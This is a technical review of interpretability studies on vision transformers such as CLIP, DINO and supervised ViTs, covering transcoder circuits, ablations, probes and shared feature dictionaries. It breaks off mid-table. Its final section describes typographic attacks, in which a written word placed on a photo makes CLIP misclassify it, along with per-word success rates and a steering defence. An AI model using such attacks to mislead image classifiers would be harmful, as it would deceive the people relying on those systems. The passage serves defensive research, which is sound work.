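Suppose a "stripes" feature has a weight of 0.8 to a "zebra" feature, and the two are active together on 2% of patches. A "coral reef" feature has a weight of 2 to "zebra", but the two are active together on only 0.01% of patches. Multiplying each weight by its frequency gives adjusted weights of 0.016 and 0.0002, so "stripes" now ranks first. Chen and colleagues call the resulting network of connections the global concept circuit. They describe it as independent of the input, which is true of the raw weights, but the frequencies depend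 on the images they used.

They extract a smaller graph for each class as follows:

1. Run the model on images of the class and select the final-layer features with the highest activations.
2. Add a small, fixed number of earlier features with the strongest adjusted connections to them.
3. Repeat from the newly added features until there are none left to add.

The starting features are the most active ones, not the ones that most affect the class logit. A "grass" feature could therefore be a starting point for zebra even if it does little to raise the zebra logit.

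### Removing ten concepts

To test the adjusted weights, Chen and colleagues chose 50 random ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the ten earlier concepts with the highest adjusted weights, replaced each with its average, and measured accuracy on validation images. For comparison, they repeated this with ten random concepts and with the top ten ranked by raw weight or co-activation alone.

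| Model | Nothing removed | Top ten by adjusted weight | Top ten by raw weight | Top ten by co-activation | Ten random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 22% | 48% | 50% | 66% |
| Supervised ViT | 70% | 44% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| DINO | 76% | 62% | 67% | 72% | 73% |

These are large effects for ten concepts out of about 74,000. In every model, the adjusted weights also identified more important concepts than either of their two components did alone.

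Removing random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 66%, although Chen and colleagues describe the effect as minimal. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so this is about 150 more correct answers out of 2,500. Some of the removed concepts may have supported competing classes. If the ablated runs also replaced the real MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions, that could have changed the accuracy too. Whatever the cause, a six-point shift from removing random concepts makes DINO's 14-point drop less impressive.

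Random concepts are also a weak control, because most are inactive on most patches, so removing them changes little. A better control is to remove concepts that are often active together with the class's features. Removing the concepts with the highest adjusted weights lowered accuracy more than this control did, by 28 points in CLIP, 10 in DINO and 18 in the supervised ViT.

CLIP's larger drop could mean that it relies on fewer concepts. It could also mean that CLIP's transcoder isolated the important concepts better, since Chen and colleagues tuned the transcoder's size and sparsity only on a CLIP model and reused those settings for the other models.

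The ablation shows that the concepts are important for their class, but it does not show that a class subgraph is sufficient to recognise it. Chen and colleagues test sufficiency on a different kind of circuit, which they extract from individual images. In these circuits, the weight of a connection is $a_s\,\partial a_t/\partial a_s$, the source's activation times its estimated effect on the target. They sum these weights over all tokens, discard the least influential features and connections, and combine the results for each class. They then compute faithfulness with the MIB benchmark's formula, and apply the same formula to the model with the circuit removed.

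Chen and colleagues compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which also break activations into a few active features but describe the state of a single layer instead of imitating an MLP block's computation. On 50 classes, the transcoder circuits did better on both measures, in all three models and at every size. In CLIP, they were on average 24.4% more faithful, and removing them did 22.1% more damage. These results are good evidence for using transcoder features as the nodes of a circuit, but weaker evidence for the differences between the models, which the researchers derive from the global weights.

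The features can also be used to change a model's behavior. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds usually appear over water, so a classifier tends to misclassify those on land. Chen and colleagues extracted CLIP circuits from images with water and land backgrounds and removed the concepts found for only one of the two backgrounds. This raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, compared with at most 56% using sparse autoencoders. Removing the same number of randomly chosen, highly active concepts lowered accuracy to 22%.

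### Where the connections lie

A global circuit has too many connections to compare directly, so Chen and colleagues summed the adjusted weights between each pair of layers.

| Model | What they measured | How they interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Dense connections between deep layers, weak ones in the middle | Reliance on high-level concepts, which helps the model generalise |
| DINO | Strong connections between shallow and middle layers | A focus on colours and textures, which suits tasks such as labelling every pixel |
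| Supervised ViT | Mostly connections between adjacent layers | Gradual development of concepts, with easy classes recognised before the final layer |

The measurements cover all the features in each transcoder, but they come from only one network for each training method, or at most two for CLIP. The ablation test covered 50 classes but did not examine the layer patterns, so it doesn't add support for them. Chen and colleagues illustrate the patterns with the subgraph for one class, "cat". In the supervised ViT, a "cat" concept already appears in layer 8 of 12.

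The interpretations match each pattern with something the model is already known to do well, but no experiment tests the link. Showing that deep connections help CLIP generalise, for example, would require weakening them and checking whether accuracy falls more on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones. Finding a "cat" concept in layer 8 also doesn't prove that the supervised ViT could make its decision at that layer. Attaching a classifier there would test this more directly.

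The sums also partly depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If all the features in layer 6 had encoder weights and thresholds twice as large and decoder weights half as large, their activations would double, but their contributions to the predicted outputs would stay the same. The sparsity penalty would also stay the same, because it depends on the activation multiplied by the length of the decoder vector. The only part of the training loss that would change is a minor term meant to stop features from becoming permanently inactive. Yet connections into layer 6 would appear twice as strong, and connections out of it half as strong. Multiplying each connection by the source's typical activation and dividing by the target's would remove this problem.

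Because of the adjustment for co-activation, CLIP's deep connections could look dense either because the weights between deep features are large or because those features are active more often. Separate totals for weights and frequencies would show which.

### What each layer makes available

*Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, October 2026) also found something distinctive in the deepest layers of CLIP, using a different method. The study used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something from the activations of one layer, to compare CLIP with DINO and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. All three models have about a billion parameters.

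The probes had to recognise objects in photographs, recognise the printed names of the same objects, and transfer between the two. In the transfer test, a probe trained on photographs of horses might have to classify pictures of the word "horse", or the reverse. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, Karki and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfect performance is 1:

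$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{100-\text{chance}}.$$

On 143 object classes, CLIP's image recognition began to rise steeply about 40% of the way through the network, and its text recognition at about 60%. Transfer between images and words did not rise noticeably until after 90%. The three abilities also peaked in that order, and results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes followed the same pattern. DINO and MAE recognised both photographs and words well by 60–70% of their depth, but their transfer stayed near chance in every layer.

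Karki and colleagues paired 90 class names with similar-looking words, such as "horse" with "house", and found that CLIP's late transfer involved more than matching letters. In the early and middle layers, a photograph of a horse was about equally similar to both words. The correct word gained a clear advantage only in CLIP's deepest layers.

Linking pictures to words plausibly requires CLIP's deep layers to combine many features computed earlier, which could produce the dense connections that Chen and colleagues found. But a probe shows only that information is present in a layer, not how the layers are connected or whether the model uses the information. Karki and colleagues did not test a supervised ViT, so their results also do not show how CLIP differs from one.

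Their results for larger models show that a property separating CLIP from DINO at one size can appear without captions when the model and its dataset are large enough. Such differences should therefore not be attributed to captions too quickly. A DINO model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 8 billion images without captions, did show transfer between photographs and words in its deep layers. The larger dataset probably contributed, because increasing DINO from 300 million to 2 billion parameters on a fixed set of 2 billion images had little effect on transfer. Training on images rich in text also helped a little.

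### Similar layer profiles in CLIP and DINOv2

Ding, Ma and colleagues found no such contrast between CLIP and DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (October 2026). They studied how models recognise abstract ideas in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and fire. They used ordinary transcoders to trace circuits for 3,000 icons in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and in DINOv2.

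Their measure starts with one unit of credit at the class logit and passes it backwards. If two features contribute 3 and 1 to the logit, they receive 0.75 and 0.25 of the credit, and each divides its share among the earlier features that activated it. In CLIP, the credit was concentrated in the early and middle layers, with peaks in the first two layers and in the fifth and sixth, and it fell sharply in later layers. DINOv2 had a broadly similar profile. If dense deep connections were typical of CLIP, its credit should lie deeper than DINOv2's.

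This shows that the contrast between CLIP and DINO does not appear in every reasonable comparison. It does not refute the findings of Chen and colleagues, because the models, images and measures were all different. The credit measure also counts the same unit again at each earlier step, which may make the early layers look important in both models. Ding and colleagues found the clearest difference in icons containing written words, where CLIP relied much more on text features. This fits the probing results better than it fits a general difference in how the layers connect.

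Ding and colleagues' comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 also has problems. The CLIP model uses patches 32 pixels wide, while DINOv2's are 14 pixels wide. The transcoders explained 92.2% of the variance in CLIP's MLP outputs and 98.0% in DINOv2's. DINOv2 also has no text encoder, so they had to construct a target for each class, either from the average embedding of its images or from the features most associated with it. Both targets gave similar layer profiles.

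### How well transcoders can replace MLP blocks

A transcoder's connections may be poor evidence about a model that it imitates badly. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, April 2026) tested how well cross-layer transcoders imitate CLIP by replacing its MLP outputs with the transcoders' predictions. Errors in one layer could then affect the next. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with the same type of activation function that Chen and colleagues used.

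| CLIP model | Original | CLS token replaced, all layers | All tokens replaced, last five layers | All tokens replaced, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 80.4% | 80.9% | 80.2% | 71.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% | 83.1% |

Replacement works well for the CLS token and in late layers. Replacing everything lowers the B/32 model's performance by nearly nine points, but the B/16 model's by only about one. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that larger patches put more information into each token, which makes the activations harder to imitate.

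Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many predictions change. On another dataset, replacing only the CLS token in a ViT-B/32 changed accuracy by 0.07 points but altered 10.4% of the predictions. Replacing the patch tokens in all layers altered 35.2% of them.

These results matter for the model comparison because Chen and colleagues trained transcoders for both a B/32 and a B/16 CLIP model and don't make clear which one they compared with DINO and the supervised ViT, both B/16. Their transcoders have half as many features per layer as those of Chatzoudis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues trained each transcoder on 250 million tokens, or about 5 million images for a B/32 model but only 1.3 million for a B/16 model. They don't report how accurately the DINO and supervised transcoders imitate their models, so differences in transcoder quality could explain part of the result.

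Patch size could also affect the layer pattern by changing how much the CLS token counts. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that the predicted MLP output for a patch depends mostly on features from the same layer, whereas the predicted output for the CLS token depends on features from many earlier layers. The CLS token is one of 50 tokens in a B/32 model and one of 197 in a B/16 model. If Chen and colleagues averaged co-activation over all tokens, the CLS token counted about four times as much in the B/32 model, which could change the pattern even if the two networks worked in the same way.

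### Shortcuts through the transcoder

A transcoder can predict every output correctly and still misrepresent how the model computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a small network whose computation is known. The first block checks whether inputs $a$ and $b$ differ and whether $c$ and $d$ differ. The second block checks whether both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder learned to predict the final answer directly from first-layer features, with no active features in the second layer, so its circuit has one step instead of the network's two.

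The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. Chen and colleagues use the standard form, in which feature $i$ adds

$$\tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\,z_i\big)$$

to the loss. Here $W_{\text{dec},i}$ joins all the vectors that the feature writes to different layers into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has a length of $\sqrt{4}=2$. Four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. When activations are small, the penalty is roughly proportional to length, so the single feature costs about half as much. The transcoder then has a reason to let early features predict the outputs of later layers, even if the model computes those outputs through intermediate steps.

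The same study found signs of this problem in language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes gave very different explanations of the same behaviour. Without a known circuit to compare them with, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

Chen and colleagues' three transcoders have the same penalty, so the penalty alone cannot explain why their patterns differ. But shortcuts may be easier to learn in some models than in others. Shortcuts could exaggerate DINO's strong connections from shallow to middle layers. The supervised ViT's adjacent-layer connections are harder to explain this way, because shortcuts would tend to replace them with longer ones.

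Training ordinary transcoders on the same three networks would be a good check, since their features cannot write to later layers. This would lose little accuracy. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all the MLP outputs in a ViT-B/32 with those of transcoders that used a different activation function, ordinary transcoders kept 70.1% accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes and cross-layer ones kept 68.9%.

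### What else differs between the models

The models differ in more than their training method, so even a perfect transcoder would not show that the training method caused a difference between them. The same applies to Vi-CD's comparison of OpenCLIP with a supervised ViT-B.

| | Chen and colleagues | Vi-CD |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Captioned web images for CLIP, ImageNet for DINO and the supervised ViT | Captioned web images for OpenCLIP, ImageNet for ViT-B |
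| Patch width | 16 or 32 pixels for CLIP, 16 for the others | 32 pixels for OpenCLIP, probably 16 for ViT-B |
| Class readout | Not specified for CLIP, an added classifier for DINO, probably the original head for the supervised ViT | Text embeddings for OpenCLIP, a classification head for ViT-B |
| Accuracy before ablation | 60% for CLIP, 76% for DINO, 70% for the supervised ViT | 100% for both, because the search uses only correctly classified photographs |
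| Extraction settings | Tuned on CLIP and reused | Chosen separately for each model, in different logit units |

Training data is probably the most serious problem. Many of CLIP's web images contain written words, and Karki and colleagues point to earlier work in which text-rich training images accounted for much of CLIP's advantage over DINO in reading. Some apparent effects of contrastive training may therefore come from the images. Chen and colleagues also trained their transcoders only on ImageNet, which is familiar material for DINO and the supervised ViT but a narrow sample of what CLIP was trained on. CLIP's transcoder may therefore lack features for things that rarely appear in ImageNet.

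The readout also matters, because CLIP's target for a class changes with the wording of the text. This directly affects Vi-CD's circuits, because the search measures the class logit. It also affects Chen and colleagues' ablation results, but not their layer sums, which don't involve the readout.

Differences in accuracy complicate the ablation results. A model that is right only 60% of the time probably scores the correct class only slightly above the others on many photographs, so a modest disturbance can change its answer. Vi-CD starts both models at 100% accuracy, but possibly on different photographs. The comparison would be fairer if it used only photographs that both models classify correctly.

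Karki and colleagues control for more of these factors than the other studies. Their three main models are of similar size, and they describe the training data as the same. However, the names of the released models suggest that CLIP was trained on 2.5 billion images and the other two on 2 billion. No comparable set of models includes a supervised ViT.

To isolate the effect of training, researchers could train several ViT-B/16 models on the same images, some with class labels, some with captions and some with neither. They would need transcoders that imitate all the models about equally well. Training each kind of model more than once would show how much the layer patterns vary by chance. If two supervised ViTs with different random starting weights differed as much as CLIP and the supervised ViT do, the patterns would be weak evidence of an effect of supervision.

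## Features and circuits shared by separately trained models

Chen and colleagues could compare connections layer by layer because every ViT-Base model has a layer 6. Heads, neurons and learned features have no such correspondence between models, so a zebra circuit from CLIP cannot be compared component by component with one from a supervised ViT. Some researchers have instead described several models with the same set of features. In one such study, a few hundred shared features recovered most of the accuracy of class circuits in both models. But joint training rewards shared features, which may account for part of the agreement.

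### Why components do not match

Head 5 in a layer of CLIP need not have the same function as head 5 in a supervised ViT, because head numbering is arbitrary and training from different random weights can give head 5 a different function each time. Randomly shuffling the twelve heads in every layer of a ViT, along with their weights, leaves its outputs unchanged. But if the zebra circuit keeps 3 heads in a layer, the original and shuffled circuits will share on average only 0.75 head numbers in that layer. Their Jaccard similarity would be low even though the computation is identical.

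Pairing the heads correctly would solve the problem for a shuffled copy, but might not for two separately trained models. One model might detect stripes with a single head, while another uses two heads together or an MLP block. The 768 numbers in the residual stream are also in an arbitrary order, so the nodes Zhang selected in DeiT-III do not identify any nodes in CLIP.

Learned features are more promising to compare, because both models can have a feature for stripes even if they compute it differently. But separately trained sparse autoencoders also number their features independently. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, points out that the autoencoders' dictionaries (sets of features) have no built-in correspondence. Researchers can match the features afterwards, for example by comparing the images that activate them, or train one dictionary for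 all the models. *SPARC* takes the second approach with models such as DINO and CLIP.

Even when features are matched across models, it is unclear how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. Trott raises this problem for language models in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) studies the related problem of determining whether two models share an interpretation. For class circuits, one practical test is whether the features two circuits share are enough to recognise the class in both models.

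### Feature circuits in three kinds of model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied one method to a supervised ViT-B/16, a CLIP ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 ViT-B/14, but with separate dictionaries for each. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, using ImageNet photographs. If $x$ is a token's vector, the autoencoder computes

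$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The part of $x$ that the features do not reproduce, $x-\hat x$, becomes an extra node called the error term.

The residual replacement model is a graph of these features and error terms, with edges between neighbouring layers. To keep it small, the researchers averaged each feature over all the tokens in an image. They estimate the importance of an edge from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ as

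$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u'),$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset and $m$ is the class logit minus the average logit of all classes. Suppose a "stripes" feature is 3 above its median, each unit of it adds 0.5 to a "zebra" feature, and each unit of "zebra" adds 2 to $m$. The edge then has an importance of 3.

The method finds a circuit by selecting the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer with the strongest edges to them, and so on back to the first layer. It also corrects the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. Each circuit explains the model's response to one image, so it is not strictly a class circuit. The researchers warn that averaging over a class may not give a meaningful circuit, because the model may process images of the same class differently.

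They measured faithfulness with the formula of the MIB benchmark, on 1,500 ImageNet validation images. Since the formula is a ratio, the scale of CLIP's logits cancels out, which removes one of the problems in comparing Vi-CD's thresholds. The researchers limited each value to between 0 and 1, tested eleven circuit sizes from no features to all of them, and reported the area under the resulting curve:

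| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features chosen by edges, uncorrected gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features chosen by edges, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons chosen by edges, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The 94.1% figure summarizes results from circuits of very different sizes, so it does not mean that a small circuit recovers 94.1% of the class logit. A circuit with every feature gets a perfect score by definition, which is partly why even random circuits score well above zero.

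The circuits are more faithful in the supervised ViT than in CLIP, but much of that difference seems to come from the extraction method. Correcting the gradients reduced the gap from 22 percentage points to 12, although the supervised ViT also had less room to improve. The remaining gap could come from CLIP itself, its dictionaries, or errors that the correction missed.

### Measured trends and chosen examples

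Two other quantitative results hold for all three models. The researchers labelled 200 features per layer in each model, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them into categories such as colour, texture and object. In every model, simple visual features were more common in early layers, and objects and other meaningful concepts were more common in later ones. The researchers also compared circuits for pairs of photographs, subtracting the overlap expected by chance. Circuits for two photographs of the same class shared more features in later layers than in earlier ones, while the overlap between classes stayed low. These trends are similar across the models, but they do not show that any feature in CLIP corresponds to one in DINOv2.

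The evidence for shared mechanisms consists of selected examples. In the supervised ViT, the researchers traced a third-layer feature that responds to the upper half of a curve. Colour contrasts activated a line detector, lines activated a simpler curve detector, and lines and curves together activated the third-layer feature. Earlier researchers had found much the same sequence in the convolutional network InceptionV1. One curve feature from DINOv2 and one from CLIP were also activated by lines at different angles.

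The position circuits are similar examples. In the supervised ViT, detectors for small areas of the image combine into detectors for larger areas, which help a later feature respond to the left side of an object. The DINOv2 circuit responds to background at the top and bottom of the image, and the CLIP circuit responds to background at the bottom.

All three models plausibly build curves from lines, since InceptionV1 does too. But with one example per model, it is unclear how typical these circuits are. The researchers could use synthetic curves to find every curve detector in each model, then count how many depend mainly on line detectors. Features with no preference for curves would provide a baseline.

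The illustrated circuits for whole classes are even harder to compare, because each class appears for only one model. The examples include tabby cat and teapot for the supervised ViT, hare and goose for DINOv2, and tennis ball and wall clock for CLIP.

### One dictionary for several models

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary of 6,144 features on three models: a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP (a contrastive model similar to CLIP). A 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread had already introduced crosscoders, whose features can span several layers or models, and presented preliminary experiments comparing models.

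Each model $i$ has its own encoder, which turns its activations $A^{(i)}$ into a sparse code $Z$, and its own decoder $D^{(i)}$. At each training step, the procedure picks one model at random, encodes its activations on a batch of images and tries to reconstruct the activations of all $M$ models from that code:

$$Z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}(A^{(i)}-b^{(i)})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\lVert A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)}\big\rVert_F .$$

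The norm measures the total reconstruction error for model $j$. If the supervised ViT's encoder activates feature 100 on a patch of zebra stripes, the decoders for the other two models must also use feature 100 to reconstruct those models' activations for that patch. This encourages the feature to stand for stripes in all three models.

The dictionary covers only the final layer of each model, so it can show which features the models share but not how they compute them. The code explained 59–77% of the variance in the activations when the encoder and decoder belonged to the same model, and 25–45% when they belonged to different models. The models therefore have a good deal in common, but one model's code leaves most of the variance in another's activations unexplained.

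Thasarathan and colleagues used two measures to separate shared features from model-specific ones. The first, firing entropy, compares how often a feature is active in each model. If $p_i$ is the share of the feature's activations that occur in model $i$, then

$$\mathrm{FE} = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i .$$

A feature scores 1 if it is equally active in all three models, 0.63 if it is equally active in two and inactive in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. The scores clustered around 1 and 0.6, with more than 1,000 features at the upper peak and few below 0.2.

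A feature can have high entropy and still mean different things in different models. If feature 100 were active on 500 zebra patches in one model and 500 car patches in each of the others, its entropy would still be 1. The second measure, the co-fire proportion, is the share of a feature's activations in one model that occur on patches where it is active in all three. For the 100 or so most important features, this was 50–80%. Over the top 1,000, it averaged 34% in SigLIP, 33% in the supervised ViT and 27% in DINOv2.

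Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that SigLIP and the supervised ViT share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2. If so, contrastive training with text and training on labels would produce features more like each other than like those of DINOv2, which is trained without text or labels. But their measure counts only patches where a feature is active in all three models, so it cannot show which two are closest. If a feature has a lower proportion of these shared activations in DINOv2, it is active more often in that model. Counting shared activations separately for each pair of models would be a better test.

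The most widely shared features also tended to be the most important for reconstruction. Among features that were active in all three models on more than 1,000 patches, the correlation between sharing and importance was 0.89. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because a feature that is active more often has more chances to fire together with features in the other models and usually contributes more to the average reconstruction. Measuring sharing by the co-fire proportion instead of the raw count would reduce this effect.

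Some features were active almost entirely in one model. DINOv2 had features for converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the top faces of boxes. SigLIP had one for both star shapes and the written word "star", and another for musical instruments and printed notes. The SigLIP features fit the evidence from CLIP that contrastive models link pictures with words, but these are again selected examples.

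A shared feature can also differ somewhat between models. Thasarathan and colleagues generated images for each model that activate the same feature as strongly as possible. For a "brown grass" feature, some models' images also contained birds. Simple patterns such as curves appeared at a larger scale in DINOv2's images than in the other models' images.

### The overlap between class circuits

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach from features to circuits. Its Universal Circuits use a cross-layer transcoder that spans many layers of two models, so both models' circuits consist of features from one dictionary. The researchers prune these features to get each model's circuit for a class, and can then compare the two circuits directly.

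Thasarathan and colleagues report that the features common to both circuits, typically a few hundred per pair of models, give 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features in the shared dictionary appear in only one model's circuit. For example, both models might have features for stripes, manes and grass. If one model's zebra circuit keeps stripes and manes and the other's keeps stripes and grass, the circuits share only stripes. They attribute such differences to the weight each model gives to shared concepts.

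Accuracy can be high even when two circuits overlap only moderately. If one circuit has 600 features, the other has 500 and they share 300, their Jaccard similarity is 300/800, or 0.375. The shared features could still account for most of the accuracy, with the others contributing little or duplicating them.

Only the abstract of the study is publicly available. It describes the networks as pairs of "standard large vision models" without naming them, so it is unclear whether the result covers CLIP and a supervised ViT. The 89–98% accuracy is relative to the full circuits, not the original models. If a full circuit were right on 80% of images, the intersection would be right on 71–78%. The abstract does not give the circuits' own accuracy or their false-positive rate on other classes.

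Intersecting two circuits from the same model, extracted with different photographs, would make the result easier to interpret. If repeated runs varied, as they did for Żukowska and colleagues, some features would be kept by only one model because of the pruning, not because the models differ.

The other comparison is with a circuit of the same size chosen from one model alone. Suppose the 300 shared features give 95% of the accuracy in the first model. If that model's own 300 most important features give 96%, then selecting the features it shares with the other model finds nearly the best subset of that size. If 300 features drawn at random from the circuit also give 95%, the circuit is so redundant that the accuracy of the shared features is little evidence of what the models have in common.

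### Moving a class from one model to another

Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to another without any gradient steps in the new model, meaning that they did not train it on the class. The abstract does not explain the procedure, but a shared dictionary suggests a simple way to do it. If $\alpha_k$ is the effect of feature $k$ on the zebra logit in model A, and $z_k^{(B)}$ is the activation of the same feature in model B, then model B could compute a zebra score as

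$$s_{\text{zebra}}^{(B)} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, z_k^{(B)} .$$

Suppose model A adds 2 to the zebra logit for each unit of "stripes" and 1 for each unit of "mane". If these features have activations of 3 and 2 in model B, applying model A's weights to them gives a zebra score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. This works without training model B on zebras, as long as the two features have roughly the same meaning in both models.

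A successful transfer is stronger evidence of a shared meaning than two features being active on the same images, because the features have to work in the new model. But the dictionary had to be trained on both models' activations. If its training images included zebras, model B's encoder may have learned to detect them during that training. Training the dictionary without any zebra photographs would test this.

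The transfer also needs to beat simpler methods that use no gradient steps. One such method averages model B's embeddings of a few zebra photographs and classifies new images by their similarity to that average. If model B is CLIP, it can recognise a new class from its name alone. The abstract reports the transfer of only one class, so it is unclear how often the transfer works.

### Whether joint training creates the overlap

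A dictionary shared across models favours features that the models have in common. Suppose the supervised ViT's encoder has room for one more active feature on a patch. A "stripes" feature would reduce the reconstruction error by 1 in each of three models, while another feature would reduce it by 2 in the supervised ViT and by 0 in the other two. Training favours "stripes" because its total reduction is 3 rather than 2, even though the other feature describes the supervised ViT better. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that their universal autoencoder has this bias.

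The encoder can also pick up information that its own model doesn't use. Because the supervised ViT's encoder is trained to help reconstruct DINOv2's activations, it may learn to detect any trace of perspective lines in the supervised ViT. As with a probe, detecting a trace does not show that the trace affects how the model classifies images. Pruning a circuit by its effect on the class should remove many such features, provided that the transcoder has not learned a shortcut.

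Comparison with separately trained autoencoders gives mixed evidence about the size of the bias. Thasarathan and colleagues paired each feature in the universal dictionary with the most suitable one in a dictionary trained on a single model, and counted a match when their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Only 23% of features had a match in SigLIP, 26% in DINOv2 and 38% in the supervised ViT, compared with none for random vectors. The 1,000 features most often active in all three models at once matched better, with an average similarity of 0.40 in SigLIP, 0.65 in DINOv2 and 0.52 in the supervised ViT, compared with 0.30, 0.36 and 0.41 for the whole dictionary. The most widely shared features are therefore less likely to be products of joint training.

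The low overall match is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two autoencoders trained separately on the same model can also learn different features. If two ordinary dictionaries for the supervised ViT matched on only 40% of their features, the universal dictionary's 38% would be about as high as one could expect.

The most direct control for circuits is to train a separate transcoder for each model, extract the class circuits, and only then match their features on held-out images. If the matched features still gave about 90% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models, joint training could not be the reason. If accuracy fell sharply, poor matching might be the cause, so the procedure should first be tested on two transcoders for a single model.

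A second control is to train a shared dictionary on one trained model and one with random weights. Even a random network's activations carry information about colours and edges, so the two models would probably appear to share some features. Two supervised ViTs with different starting weights would again be a useful baseline. If CLIP and a supervised ViT shared almost as many features as those two ViTs share with each other, and far more than either shared with a random network, the overlap would be good evidence that different kinds of training lead to similar circuits.

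## Circuits behind typographic attacks on CLIP

A typographic attack uses a written word to change how CLIP classifies a picture. If someone sticks a note with the word "goose" on a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify the picture as a goose. Goh and colleagues first described these attacks in 2021. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) collected real photographs of them. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that 99 vision-language models lost an average of 26% in accuracy on these photographs.

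CLIP can therefore reach the label "goose" by two routes, from the bird's appearance or from the written word. Researchers can add or remove the word, so they know exactly what the second route should respond to. Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for this route in OpenCLIP and interfered with them. This stopped most of the attacks, but it is weaker evidence that the circuits contain the right connections.

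### Why caption training makes CLIP prone to the attack

Captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, such as the name on a shopfront. CLIP can match these pictures to their captions by reading the words, so training rewards it for placing an image of a written word near the text embedding of that word. A note with "goose" written on it therefore moves the image towards the text embedding for the goose class. Supervised training on ImageNet labels rewards this association much less. Reading alone is not enough for the attack, since the DINO model that Karki and colleagues tested could read words but hardly linked them to photographs.

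The training images matter too. *Less is More* (2023) found that CLIP models were more robust when trained on data with the text regions filtered out or blurred. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared two medical CLIP models and found that a simple classifier could identify added words more easily from the X-ray model's activations than from the skin-lesion model's. X-rays often carry printed markers such as "R", which may explain the difference.

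### Reversing the image pairs

Vi-CD finds a class circuit by comparing a photograph of an object with a copy that lacks the object. To find an attack circuit, Żukowska and colleagues instead used a photograph with an added word as the original and the same photograph without the word as the altered image. The search can then discard edges that carry only information about the object and keep those that matter for the word's effect.

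The researchers first tried 29 words from ImageNet class names in three layouts: one large word, many small copies, and text along the border. When placed along the border, "orange" changed the model's answer to "orange" on 83.2% of photographs, while "projectile" never succeeded. They then extracted circuits for 13 of the more effective words.

### How steering works

Steering changes a model's activations along a chosen direction while it processes an image. Żukowska and colleagues estimated the direction from 160 pairs of photographs with and without text. If $r_{i,j,p}$ is the output of component $j$ at token $p$ for pair $i$, the direction is

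$$v_{j,p}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{r^{\text{text}}_{i,j,p}}{\lVert r^{\text{text}}_{i,j,p}\rVert}-\frac{r^{\text{no text}}_{i,j,p}}{\lVert r^{\text{no text}}_{i,j,p}\rVert}\right).$$

This is the average difference that the text makes after each output has been rescaled to length 1. (The formula follows the paper's appendix. One line of the printed algorithm uses the same activation for both terms, which would make every difference zero.)

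When the model processes a new image, steering measures how far the output $h_p$ of each sending component in the circuit points in the text direction, and subtracts some of that part:

$$c_p=\frac{\langle h_p,v_{j,p}\rangle}{\lVert v_{j,p}\rVert^2+\varepsilon},\qquad h_p^{\text{steered}}=h_p-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c_p)\,v_{j,p}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so steering doesn't change an output that points away from the text direction.

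Suppose the output is (3, 4) and the text direction is (0.5, 0). Then $c_p$ is 1.5/0.25 = 6, and the part along the text direction is (3, 0). A strength of 0.5 removes half of that part and leaves (1.5, 4), while a strength of 1 removes all of it and leaves (0, 4). The second number does not change, so a head that carries information about both text and fur can still pass on what it carries about fur.

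### Attack success and accuracy

| Layout used | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy on clean images, before → after | Accuracy on attacked images, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
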